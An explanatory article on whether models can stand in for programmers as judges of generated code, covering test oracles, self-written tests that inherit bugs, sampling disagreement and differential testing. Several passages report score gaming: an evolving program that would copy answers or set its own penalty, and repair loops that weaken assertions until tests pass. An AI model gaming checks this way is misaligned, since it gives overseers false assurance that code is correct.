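# Simulated programmers as judges of machine-written software, and why human checking remains

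## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Automated programming is the production of software by a machine from a statement of what a person wants. Researchers have tried random variation with selection, search guided by formal logic and, most recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. All of these methods produce more programs than anyone wants to keep, so something has to separate the good ones from the bad. A person usually makes the final decision, often the programmer who made the request. That person reads slowly, looks at one program at a time and gets tired. The proposal is to have a model of the programmer judge the programs instead. It has come up in several forms, some speculative and some in working code.

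### The loop

Someone requests a program, and the generating system writes a candidate, meaning a program not yet accepted. A computer runs the candidate on some inputs. A judge, which may be a person or a model, looks at the result and accepts or rejects the candidate. After a rejection, the system revises the candidate or writes a new one, and the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes the everyday loop between user and agent. A user asks for a "like" button on a web page. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result, and the user checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. The agent's own turn contains a smaller loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Users can also hand over part of the checking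 by writing a stopping condition, such as a score of 90 on a web-page quality test. A separate evaluator model then sends the agent back to work until the page reaches that score or the allotted tries run out.

*Automatic programming, an example*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a much simpler version, a program named Critticall. The post's author gave it each planet's nearest and farthest distance from the Sun and its orbital period in days, and had it search for a rule connecting them. Critticall inserts random commands into a short program. If the change breaks the syntax or causes a runtime error, it restores the last working version. Otherwise it computes a penalty from the gap between the guessed and true periods, and keeps the change if the penalty is no larger than the best so far. After several hours it had twelve lines of code whose error was at most 1.08 per cent for any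 of the nine planets (including Pluto). The code was nearly unreadable, but a commenter tidied it up and found that it contained Kepler's third law.

No person looked at any of the intermediate candidates. A few lines of arithmetic scored them, and even that arithmetic had to be protected by blocking the evolving code from accessing two variables, the true period and the penalty. According to the post, access to the true period would have produced a program that copied the answer, and access to the penalty could have let a program derail the process by setting its own penalty to minus a million.

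The programmer Simon Willison advised in 2025 that agent loops suit problems "with clear success criteria" whose solutions take a lot of trial and error. The planets problem fits because a table of correct answers was available from the start, but most requests for software don't come with such a table.

### What the programmer wants and what the programmer wrote

Take a small request: "Write a function that removes duplicates from our mailing list." Suppose the list looks like this.

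| Row | Name | Address | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa Lind | rosa@example.org | 2019 |
| 2 | Omar Haddad | omar@example.org | 2020 |
| 3 | Rosa Lind-Berg | Rosa@example.org | 2024 |
| 4 | Omar Haddad | omar@example.org | 2025 |

Rows 2 and 4 share an address, so one of them should go. Rows 1 and 3 are duplicates only if capital letters don't matter. If they are duplicates, the program could keep either the older record or the newer one, which has what looks like Rosa's current surname. The program could also either preserve the list's original order or change it, since a common and quick way to find duplicates is to sort the list so that equal entries end up side by side. Two options on each of three points make eight programs that all fit the one-sentence request, and on these four rows they return eight different lists.

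*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses a similar example. Asked to remove duplicates from the numbers 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A typical language model picks the first reading, and its code looks fine to a user who wanted the second. For a mailing list the second reading would be silly, since Omar would stop getting mail. A human developer sees that at once from knowing what mailing lists are for, and can ask about anything still unclear.

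Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. *Intent* here covers everything the user wants the software to do, including wishes not yet written down or even formed. Our programmer may have had no view about capital letters until row 3 turned up. A *specification* is a written statement, in plain or formal language, of what a program must do. The request above is already a specification, though not a detailed one. More exacting specifications range from single examples of input and output, to conditions that the computer checks while the program runs, to logical statements that a proof tool can check for every possible input.

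A commenter on jacobt's *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, another LessWrong post, insisted that a real specification is a blueprint, complete enough to build the thing from. jacobt replied that a specification is a verifier, which lets you tell whether a finished object fits it. The verifier sense is the useful one for a judge, who has a finished candidate to look at and doesn't need to know how to write it.

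There are then two things to check, whether the program meets its specification and whether the specification matches the programmer's intent. Software engineers call the first check *verification* and the second *validation*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Barry Boehm's 1984 wording, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" Suppose our programmer writes down that no address may appear twice in the output. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification. So does one that keeps both rosa@example.org and Rosa@example.org, if it compares addresses character by character, but neither function does what the programmer wants. A program can also fail its specification and still match the intent. Suppose a programmer in a hurry writes "keep the earliest record", but the function keeps the latest. On seeing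 Rosa's new surname, the programmer realises that they wanted the latest all along.

### Where verdicts come from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes a test as having four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the *test oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. The paper's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. To check that answer, the oracle must have a source for the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. That rule is easy to find, but for most programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This difficulty is known as the oracle problem.

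The standard map of the subject is Barr, Harman and colleagues' *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey that predates the wide use of language models. It defines a test oracle D as a partial function from observed behaviour to true or false, "partial" meaning that on some behaviour it may give no verdict at all. The survey also imagines a perfect oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody possesses outside trivial cases. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever it accepts really is correct. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything correct. An unsound oracle produces *false accepts*, passing a program that does not do what the person wanted, and an incomplete one can produce *false rejects*, failing a program that does. (Lahiri applies the same two words to specifications the other way round, with "sound" meaning that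 no valid program gets rejected. The plainer terms are harder to mix up.)

Both errors occur in ordinary testing. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives two examples from the tester Doug Hoffman. In the first, a program adds 2 and 2 and gets 4, as expected, but takes ten hours. In the second, a printer fails to produce a test page within the expected minute because a colleague has just sent it a long document, so waiting was correct. An automated check would get both cases wrong, but most people testing by hand would notice the ten hours and the colleague and get both right. Kaner concludes that an oracle is a tool that helps someone decide, and that it will sometimes point to the wrong decision.

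Barr and colleagues sort the ways of getting a verdict into four groups. Applied to the mailing list, they look like this:

- Specified: the programmer has written a condition into the code, for instance that no address appears twice in the output, and the computer checks it on every run.
- Derived: the verdict comes from some other artefact or from a known property of the task. Last year's version of the function could supply the expected output. Or the tester could run the function on its own output, which should change nothing.
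- Implicit: some behaviour is wrong for nearly any program, such as crashing on an empty list.
- Human: the programmer looks at the output and says, "No, keep the newer Rosa."

The survey counted 694 publications between 1978 and 2012, of which 317 concerned specified, 245 derived and 76 implicit oracles. Only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available, although according to the survey that is the normal situation in industry.

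The human comes last in this list for two reasons. First, people must spend effort writing oracles and judging results, which the survey calls human oracle cost, so testers turn to a person only when nothing that takes less effort will do. Second, a person has information the other sources lack. Barr and colleagues mention informal specifications, expectations, norms and knowledge of the particular field. All eight versions of the mailing-list function can run without crashing, leave their own output unchanged, and satisfy the rule that no address appears twice, if the rule compares addresses exactly. Choosing among them depends on a preference about Rosa's record, which so far exists only in the programmer's head, if it exists at all. The survey allows, as a philosophical position, that a human oracle could be both sound and complete, because on that view "correctness becomes a subjective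 human assessment."

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one, and sorted them by where the verdict gets its authority, meaning what one would point to in order to defend it. Most of their seven categories have a counterpart in the older survey. The one that language models added is a verdict that rests on the model's own knowledge, which was absorbed in training and isn't written down anywhere that people could inspect. Mughal and Bilal also separate a verdict's authority from the mechanism that produced it. "The model judged it" describes only the mechanism, because the model may have relied on a specification, on criteria that a person supplied, or on nothing outside itself.

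### A stand-in for the programmer

The proposal replaces the programmer who judges the output with a *simulated programmer*, any model built to respond as a programmer would, and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. The model examines the output and accepts or rejects it. In Mughal and Bilal's terms, the mechanism is a model, but the authority is meant to be a person's. The simulated programmer would replace *human-in-the-loop checking*, in which a real person gives some of the verdicts while the system is still producing programs.

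Simulated programmers could judge machine-written software much faster than humans can. Suppose writing a candidate program takes one minute, running it takes another, and a human programmer needs 28 minutes to get round to it and decide. Each cycle lasts half an hour. If a simulated programmer decides in a second, the cycle drops to about two minutes. A thousand copies could examine a thousand candidates at once, and they would judge the last one of the day as attentively as the first. Faster judging can't shorten the cycle below two minutes, because the writing and running still take that long. Robin Hanson's *Em Software Engineering Bleg*, a blog post about how simulated minds would write software, quotes François-René Rideau on the consequence. To a programmer running at very high speed, the computer would seem slow, and a bug that wasted a run would mean a long wait, as in the days of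 punch cards.

"Simulated programmer" can mean very different things, and at least three versions need separating.

The most demanding kind of simulation is an *emulation*, a model that reproduces one person's mind exactly. Nobody has built one. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, describes whole brain emulation as a detailed model of a brain that can substitute for it at various tasks. With enough computing power, such models could multiply quickly and run faster than people. An emulation of our programmer, shown row 3, would react just as the programmer would, even realising at the same moment that capital letters are an issue. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online discussion notes, points out that a less exact copy might be humanlike without being anyone in particular, or might resemble people on some tasks and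 be alien in other respects.

A more modest version is a model fitted to one programmer's recorded behaviour: what they have asked for, accepted, rejected and complained about. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users this way from recorded sessions with coding agents. If our programmer has twice objected to tools that reorder files, the records give the model a basis for rejecting a function that sorts the list, but they may contain nothing about Rosa's surname.

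In the third version, a general model trained on many people's verdicts predicts whether a human would approve of a given program, without copying any individual. The LessWrong proposal by jacobt sketches this approach for designing safe AI systems. A model would be trained on designs and human ratings of them, then used to write new designs that it predicts people will rate highly. Such a model naturally returns a probability instead of a yes or no, which fits Barr and colleagues' definition of a probabilistic oracle. It might learn that most people who clean mailing lists ignore capitals, but it would have no specific information about this programmer.

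Current practice also includes a simpler method than any of these, which is to list the steps a reviewer would take without modeling the reviewer. Anthropic's guide suggests that users write their own checking routine into a file. Its sample file instructs the agent to verify a change to a web page "the way a human reviewer would" by opening the page, clicking the new control, comparing screenshots from before and after, and looking for new errors.

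"Speeding up" programming also has two meanings. One is shortening development, the time between the request and a program that the programmer accepts, which a faster judge would do. The other is making the program itself run faster, which the scoring rule in jacobt's proposal rewards. The rule takes the quality of an answer, from 0 to 1, and subtracts a small penalty for each step of computation. At the post's sample rate of one millionth per step, a perfect answer that took 200,000 steps scores 0.8.

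On a mailing list of 100,000 rows, a function that looks for duplicates by comparing every address with every other makes nearly five billion comparisons. A function that instead keeps a table of the addresses it has already seen needs only one look-up per row, and can return the same list. If the programmer is already happy with the slow function, it can serve as a *reference program*, an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct when a new version is checked.

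## Why can't the system that writes the program decide whether it is right?

Without a reference program to supply correct answers, the system can check its program only against the request and tests it writes itself. It can run those tests far faster than a person could read the code. How strongly a pass suggests that the program is right depends on how many wrong programs would also have passed and on where the expected answers came from.

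### How many programs pass the same tests

A function that takes three bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit has eight possible inputs. It can give either of two answers to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Testing five of the inputs against known correct answers leaves eight functions, because each test rules out half of those remaining. These eight agree on the tested inputs and include every possible combination of answers to the other three. On any one of those three inputs, four of the functions return 0 and four return 1, so passing the five tests gives no reason to prefer either answer. In general, testing k of the inputs to an n-bit function leaves 2^(2ⁿ − k) functions. For a six-bit function, more than four billion remain after half of the 64 inputs are tested.

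The mailing list works the same way. Suppose the rule for merging two rows depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the addresses match (ignoring capitals), whether the names match, and whether both rows date from the same year. There are again 256 possible rules. The four rows form six pairs, but only three different combinations of these facts occur among them.

| Pair | Same address? | Same name? | Same year? |
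|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 2 and 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Rows 1 and 3 | yes | no | no |
| The other four pairs | no | no | no |

Even if the programmer gives a verdict on all six pairs, 32 rules still pass. Half of them would merge two people called Omar Haddad who have different addresses and joined in different years. The tests can't catch this because the list contains no such pair.

Most of the 32 rules are silly, so their number alone is a weak argument. A language model favours the kind of rule that people write, and will usually handle the untested cases sensibly. But those cases are then decided by the model's guess rather than by the tests, and sensible rules also disagree on some of them. For example, a program could reasonably keep either Rosa's older record or her newer one.

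A commenter on *Automatic programming, an example* estimated how well tests could filter out incorrect programs. Suppose a generator produces a correct program once in ten billion attempts. If each of five tests eliminates 99 per cent of the programs that passed the earlier ones, a program that passes all five has a decent chance of being correct. The commenter conceded that such tests may be hard to find, since a new test often eliminates mostly the same programs as the earlier ones. The calculation also assumes that every correct program passes every test, so whoever writes the tests must already know the right answers.

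Test suites written by people also let wrong programs pass. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with model-written ones and reran each project's tests. GPT-4o's code passed for 124 of the 212 changes. The researchers then inspected all 212 by hand and found faults including wrong solutions and patches that did nothing.

### The orbit-time program

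Critticall's search for a rule linking the planets' distances to their orbital periods shows how far an automatic score can go, because here the right answer is a known law. The post's author wrote the scoring rule by hand. It computes a penalty, stored in a variable called "bad". If T is the true period in days and d is the number of days by which the guess misses it, then

bad = d + (10,000 × d / T)²

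The second term squares the percentage error, counted in hundredths of a per cent, and is usually much larger than the first. Missing Mercury's 88-day period by one day adds about 12,800 points to the penalty. A program could miss Pluto's 90,613-day period by some 980 days for about the same penalty. Someone who needed to predict dates might have preferred to measure the error in days. The author cared about percentages, and nothing in the search could have revealed that preference.

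The evolving code had no access to the true period or the penalty. A later version also set a scratch variable to zero before the code ran, because otherwise the search would have exploited whatever value was left in it. All such shortcuts count as success under the penalty, and only someone who knows what the penalty was for can recognize them as cheating.

One reader translated the twelve evolved lines into English. Add the nearest and farthest distances, divide by 1,024 and subtract a twelfth. Combine the result with the number 12 by a bitwise operation, which works on individual binary digits. Multiply by the square root, apply another bitwise operation with 12, and divide by 12. Without the bitwise steps and the rounding, this becomes

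period = 1/12 × (11/12 × (nearest + farthest) / 1,024)^(3/2)

with distances in thousands of kilometres. For Earth it gives 365.3 days. Half the sum of the two distances is the orbit's semi-major axis, so the period grows as the 3/2 power of that axis, which is Kepler's third law.

The bitwise steps have no place in the law. Readers took them for overfitting, meaning adjustments that fit the given data and nothing else. They matter most for small orbits, and Mercury, which has the smallest, came out with an error of 0.00 per cent. The post's author also tried the program on Halley's comet and six asteroids, which had played no part in the evolution. The average error there was about 2 per cent, against 0.4 for the planets. As one commenter pointed out, even this check had a gap: none of the seven bodies had an orbit as small as Mercury's, so an adjustment that helped only Mercury couldn't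 show up. (The same commenter couldn't reproduce the stated errors.)

Another reader gave the problem to a different tool, Eureqa, which within seconds proposed that the period is 0.01239 times the farthest distance. That formula is right for Pluto to within 30 days, but it gives Earth a year of 1,884 days. The person who called it "very wrong, silly even" in a reply already had Kepler's law to compare it with.

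### When the code and the tests share a mistake

The mailing list has no table of correct answers, so a model that tests its own function has to make up the expected answers too. Suppose it takes "duplicates" to mean addresses that are identical character by character. It writes a function that keeps both of Rosa's rows, then a test that expects both rows. The test passes, which shows the programmer only that the function matches the model's interpretation of "duplicates."

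This can happen because the model copies the mistake from the code in front of it, or because it misreads the request twice. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of seeing the faulty code. They had five language models write ten programs for each task in three collections of Python exercises. They kept only programs that gave wrong answers, and dropped the easy cases, which failed more than half of the reference tests. The models then wrote tests, and a test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation.

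Giving the model the description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Having the model reason step by step, summarise the code first or question its own tests didn't help much either. With self-questioning, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but these still found fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Almost every set of tests ran more than 90 per cent of the program's lines. That proportion, called coverage, is a popular measure of test quality, but *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found it a poor guide when the tests come from code that already contains the bug.

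Hiding the code stops a model from copying the code's mistakes, but the tests still caught only 25 per cent of the faults. Some of the missed faults presumably affect inputs that no test tried. Others probably arose because the model misread the description the same way both times, which hiding the code can't fix.

These were short exercises. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from open-source Java projects, each paired with its repair. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 methods (functions within a larger program). One method compares two pieces of text and should return true if they match, even when Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returns false in that case, and a model given this version wrote a test requiring false.

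Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy. The model first writes a description of what the method is meant to do, and then writes tests from that description with the code removed. The averages were:

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
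| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most tests don't distinguish the buggy version from the repaired one, since the two agree on most inputs. Adding a description without removing the code achieved little. Removing the code helped, but the description came from buggy code and sometimes included the same bug.

Better models may not solve this. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also wrote the most bug-asserting tests from buggy code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of these tests and 0.72 for their share of the total. The share is the fairer measure because some models write more tests overall. A model that follows code accurately will also follow its mistakes. None of these studies tried the largest models of late 2026. Those models may misread requests less often, but their tests still wouldn't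 be independent of their code.

### Tests from requirements, and tests repaired until they pass

If code misleads a model, one alternative is to give the model only a statement of what the user needs. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) reports a pilot of this approach on ten bugs from Defects4J. The researchers wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug by working backwards from its repair. Five models then wrote oracles from the requirement and a bare outline of the method. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' oracle on 88.9 per cent of test cases and with the program on 85.9 per cent. Three of the other four also agreed more often with the researchers' oracle than with the program, by two or three percentage points.

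The average combines very different results on individual bugs. Every model was perfect on a bug about time zones, and none did well on one about choosing a number type by counting decimal digits. Ten bugs from one library are also limited evidence, and the people who wrote these requirements had the unusual advantage of having already seen the correct program.

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) found that models wrote correct checks more often when they saw more of the buggy code, but mainly because more of their checks compiled. The study took 36 recent Java bugs and gave two older models a test that triggers each bug, with the expected result removed. The models restored a correct check in 40.7 per cent of attempts when they saw only the test, and in 53.6 per cent when they also saw the whole buggy class. The share of checks that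 compiled rose from 49 to 76 per cent, but the share of those that were correct fell from roughly 83 to 70 per cent. The models were also given an input already known to expose the bug, which they wouldn't have in practice.

When a generated test fails, either the program or the test may be wrong. Many tools assume the test is wrong and have the model repair it. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, studied how this changes tests, using 500 Java tests that each lacked a final check. One system, ChatAssert, first wrote a check that a connection pool contained exactly one connection under the name "default". The check failed because the name was wrong. One round of repair weakened it to requiring more than zero connections. Another weakened it to requiring only that the pool object exist, which passed but would also pass with almost any fault in the program.

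With GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert's repairs raised the pass rate from 61.4 per cent for a single attempt to 73.2 per cent. Li and colleagues also planted small faults in the programs and compared how well each method's checks caught them, using the 183 tests that all the methods had passed. Relative to the developers' own checks, those from the single attempt scored 91.7 per cent and the repaired ones 86.3 per cent. A check that is always true scored 41.9 per cent, because some faults break a test before it reaches the check. The experiment treats the current program as correct, so it measures protection against future mistakes. A method that made no repairs but gave the model selected values from the running program beat both the single attempt and ChatAssert on pass rate and fault detection.

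Bad tests can also remain in use long after the conversation that produced them. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, choosing only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the changed code. Depending on the library, 8 to 17 per cent of its tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty version and failing on the correct one, while 2.4 to 4.8 per cent revealed it. After several further changes to the library, 83 to 91 per cent of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault. When a developer eventually corrects such a fault, the test fails, turning a false accept into a false reject, and the developer has to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong.

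### Disagreement among samples

A model can reveal some of its errors without any oracle if it answers the same request several times. When two programs return different results for the same input, and only one result can be right, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement. They define a model's *incoherence* on a task, I, as the probability that two independently generated programs disagree on a typical input. Its error, E, is the probability that one generated program gives the wrong output on a typical input. Then

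I ≤ 2E

Two programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that they disagree is at most 2E.

Suppose a model writes many versions of the mailing-list function, and 60 per cent keep Rosa's older record while 40 per cent keep the newer. Two versions picked at random disagree about her with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the error on this input must be at least half that, 0.24. The actual error is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on which record the programmer wants to keep. If every version keeps the older record, incoherence is zero and the bound gives no information, because the error could be either 0 or 1.

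Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where the model made errors, the programs showed some disagreement in 69 per cent on MBPP and 66 per cent on HumanEval. Where all the programs agreed, the average error was still 19 per cent on MBPP, against 30 overall, and 5 per cent on HumanEval, against 11. More samples help only up to a point, because even fifty programs from one model can share a misreading. For GPT-4o on MBPP, going from ten programs per task to fifty raised the detection rate from 72 to 81 per cent and the cost from $9 to $44.

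Valentin and colleagues reported no false alarms, and the inequality guarantees this as long as each task has exactly one correct output per input. Ordinary requests often allow several correct outputs. If our programmer doesn't care what order the list comes back in, a version that sorts it and a version that keeps the original order can return different outputs and both be correct.

### What running more tests can't supply

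Coding agents usually improve one program over many rounds, feeding test results back to the model each time. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on what this can achieve. It treats the request as a summary that loses some of what the user wants. The model can learn about its environment by running programs, for example to see how a library behaves, but it can learn what the user wants only from the request.

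The analysis splits a candidate's true success into a visible part, the share of the model's own tests that it passes, and a hidden part, which is whatever correction is needed to get from there to the truth. It assumes that the two parts are statistically independent. It also assumes that the model proposes each candidate with the probability that this candidate is the best one, given the results so far, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. Over T rounds, the expected total shortfall compared with always having the best program is then at most

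β√(T × Γ) + T × Δ

Γ measures the model's total uncertainty, across all rounds, about how its programs will do on its tests, and β grows slowly with the number of possible candidates. Δ is the shortfall per round that would remain even if the model could predict every test result. Dividing by T gives the average per round. If Γ levels off, the first term of that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so after a hundred rounds it is a tenth of what it was after one, while the second term stays at Δ.

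The assumptions are debatable. Independence is a strong assumption when the hidden part is the truth minus the visible part, and the evidence that language models approximate Thompson sampling is indirect. Still, the pattern appears in experiments. Menet and colleagues estimated Δ by comparing a model that received results from the true tests with one that had only its own tests. After ten rounds with a Qwen3 model, the gap was about 31 percentage points on a hard set of library-based tasks (BigCodeBenchHard), 16 on quantum programming tasks and roughly zero on LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions usually include worked examples of input and output.

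Part of that gap probably comes from poor tests rather than vague requests. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, improved a lot with the true tests but hardly at all with their own, although all the models had the same descriptions. Menet and colleagues also estimated Δ without the true tests, using disagreement among a model's late candidates. The estimates were lower on both sets they tried, at 27 points instead of 31 and 12 instead of 16, as expected if the candidates share some of their mistakes.

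### Where self-checking works

The same experiments contain the best case for letting the system judge itself. On the LeetCode puzzles, a model with only its own tests did almost as well as one with the true tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real issues from GitHub projects, the gap was about 5 points, which suggests that ordinary bug reports contain most of what a capable agent needs. A model's own tests can also help it choose among finished programs. On the quantum tasks, GPT-OSS-120B was given no expected answers. It was right 42 per cent of the time with a randomly chosen program, and 54 per cent when it chose among ten programs by how many of its own tests each passed.

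Many programming tasks are this easy to check, and some are easier. A system can substitute a claimed solution into its equation, or check a timetable for two classes in the same room at the same time. It can test a faster rewrite against a trusted older version, or use a proof tool to check a program against a formal specification, if the specification is right. In such cases a human checker would add delay and probably some mistakes. When a check is correct and takes little computation, the system should run it as often as is useful.

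In all these cases, somebody has already said what counts as correct, or it follows from the problem itself. Menet and colleagues tested this by adding descriptions of the true tests, with worked examples, to the quantum tasks. The improvement over ten rounds of self-testing rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. A language model wrote the added text, but it had read the true tests to do so. Similarly, adding the line "Given rows 1 and 3, return only row 3" to the mailing-list request would rule out six of the eight programs and leave only the question of order. The system could check programs against that line in a fraction of a second. It could also write the line itself, but it could just as easily write "return only row 1".

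## If the aim is only a faster program, is a human judge still needed?

A programmer whose mailing-list function is correct but slow can check a faster version's output against the original and time both. Speeding up an existing program is therefore about the best case for automation. If even this job needs a person, most other programming probably does too.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

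The standard method, *differential testing*, has four steps: generate inputs, run both versions on them, compare the outputs and time both versions.

The inputs need to be chosen with care. If a script fills a list with 100,000 random addresses of ten letters each, the chance that any two match is about one in 28,000, so a faster function that returned every list unchanged would almost certainly pass. The script has to add duplicates deliberately, including some that differ only in capitals. It should also try an empty list and a list that repeats one address throughout.

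Tools can help with this step. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications and describes two older techniques. Search-based tools repeatedly change the inputs to run more of the code. Symbolic execution uses the conditions in the code to work out which inputs lead down a given path, though the number of paths can grow too fast to follow them all.

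Next, the tester runs both versions and compares the results. Suppose the old function ignores capitalization, keeps the older record and preserves the list's order. On the four-row list it returns Rosa's 2019 record followed by Omar's from 2020, and the new version should do the same.

If the two versions agree on 10,000 random lists, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 lists of that kind. (If they disagree with probability p, the chance of N agreements is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N.) This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of list. For example, some sorting routines use one method for short lists and another for long ones, and only the short-list method reliably leaves equal entries in their original order. A function built on such a routine could keep Omar's older record in every short test list but his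 newer one in the real list of 100,000. A proof would cover every input, but most programs don't have one.

The comparison also preserves the old version's mistakes. If the old function treats an address with a stray space at the end as a different address, a new version that handles the space properly will fail the comparison.

Timing needs large inputs, because both versions finish almost instantly on four rows. It also needs repetition, because other work on the same computer slows a program unpredictably. For *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took three benchmarks in which coding agents speed up real open-source projects, with an expert's own change as the target. They reran all 740 expert changes three times on each of four types of cloud machine. In GSO, only 39 of 102 expert changes met the benchmark's own standard,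 usually a speed-up of at least 1.2 times, in every run. In SWE-Perf, the typical expert change altered the running time by just 0.03 per cent, and only 48 of 140 were faster than the original code in every run. Large gains are much more consistent across machines. In SWE-fficiency, the typical expert change cut the running time by more than half, and 470 of 498 were faster in every run.

Even with perfect timings, someone has to decide how to combine them. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that becomes ten times slower on one test and a thousand times faster on another. The geometric mean of the two speed-ups is 10, while the harmonic mean, which GSO uses, is about 0.2. The same program therefore counts as either ten times faster or five times slower. Which figure is more useful depends on how often users encounter each case.

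### Which differences matter

There are several ways to speed up the mailing-list function, and they differ in more than speed.

| Version | Work on 100,000 rows | Extra memory | Order of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair (the old version) | about 5 billion comparisons | almost none | original |
| Sort, then compare neighbours | about 1.7 million comparisons | little | alphabetical |
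| Keep a table of addresses already seen | 100,000 look-ups | up to 100,000 addresses | original |

On the four-row list, the sorting version returns Omar before Rosa. The comparison correctly flags a difference, but whether it matters depends on what the programmer does with the list. If the list goes straight into a mailing system, nobody will notice. If the programmer invites the first 500 people on the list to an event because they signed up earliest, the wrong people will get invitations. The tester could remove the difference by sorting both outputs before comparing them, but would then already be assuming that order doesn't matter.

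Programs that do arithmetic raise a similar question about rounding. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order of addition can change the result. In the usual format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Faster programs often add numbers in a different order. Requiring identical output would reject many good ones, so the tester has to choose how large a difference to allow.

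People choose quite different tolerances. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks in which a language model writes a *kernel*, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic of an AI system on a graphics processor. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes an optimisation system, tightened the benchmark's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to suit production use. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001. If the old program gives 1 and the new one gives 1.005, the new one passes at 0.01 but fails at the other two. A person who knows what the numbers are for can judge which tolerance is sensible.

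A faster program may need more memory. Zhang and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the correct kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, raised peak memory use. They point out that a kernel that runs twice as fast but uses three times the memory may crash in production. An automatic score can include memory, which is easy to measure, but someone must first decide how much extra memory a given gain in speed justifies.

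Readability is harder to score. Shetty and colleagues saw agents make "bizarre non-idiomatic code changes" to gain speed, and whoever maintains the program later has to work with those changes.

### What automated optimisers have achieved

The best-known system for this work is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It runs a loop like Critticall's, but with language models in place of random changes. An engineer provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the scoring function. Gemini models then modify programs drawn from a database of earlier candidates. Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its own infrastructure.

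| Task | Result | What protected correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | the new code only ranks machines already known to be able to run the job |
| Dividing up large matrix multiplications | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | the new code changes how the work is divided, not the arithmetic |
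| Simplifying a circuit in an AI chip | removed unnecessary bits | verification tools and the chip's designers |
| Speeding up attention, a core calculation in language models | 32% faster | comparison with the old code on random inputs, then human experts |

In the scheduling and matrix tasks, the engineers restricted what AlphaEvolve could change so that a bad candidate could waste time but couldn't produce a wrong answer. Nobody had to check each candidate for correctness. The attention code had no such restriction. Comparisons on random inputs were enough to guide the search, but human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs before accepting it.

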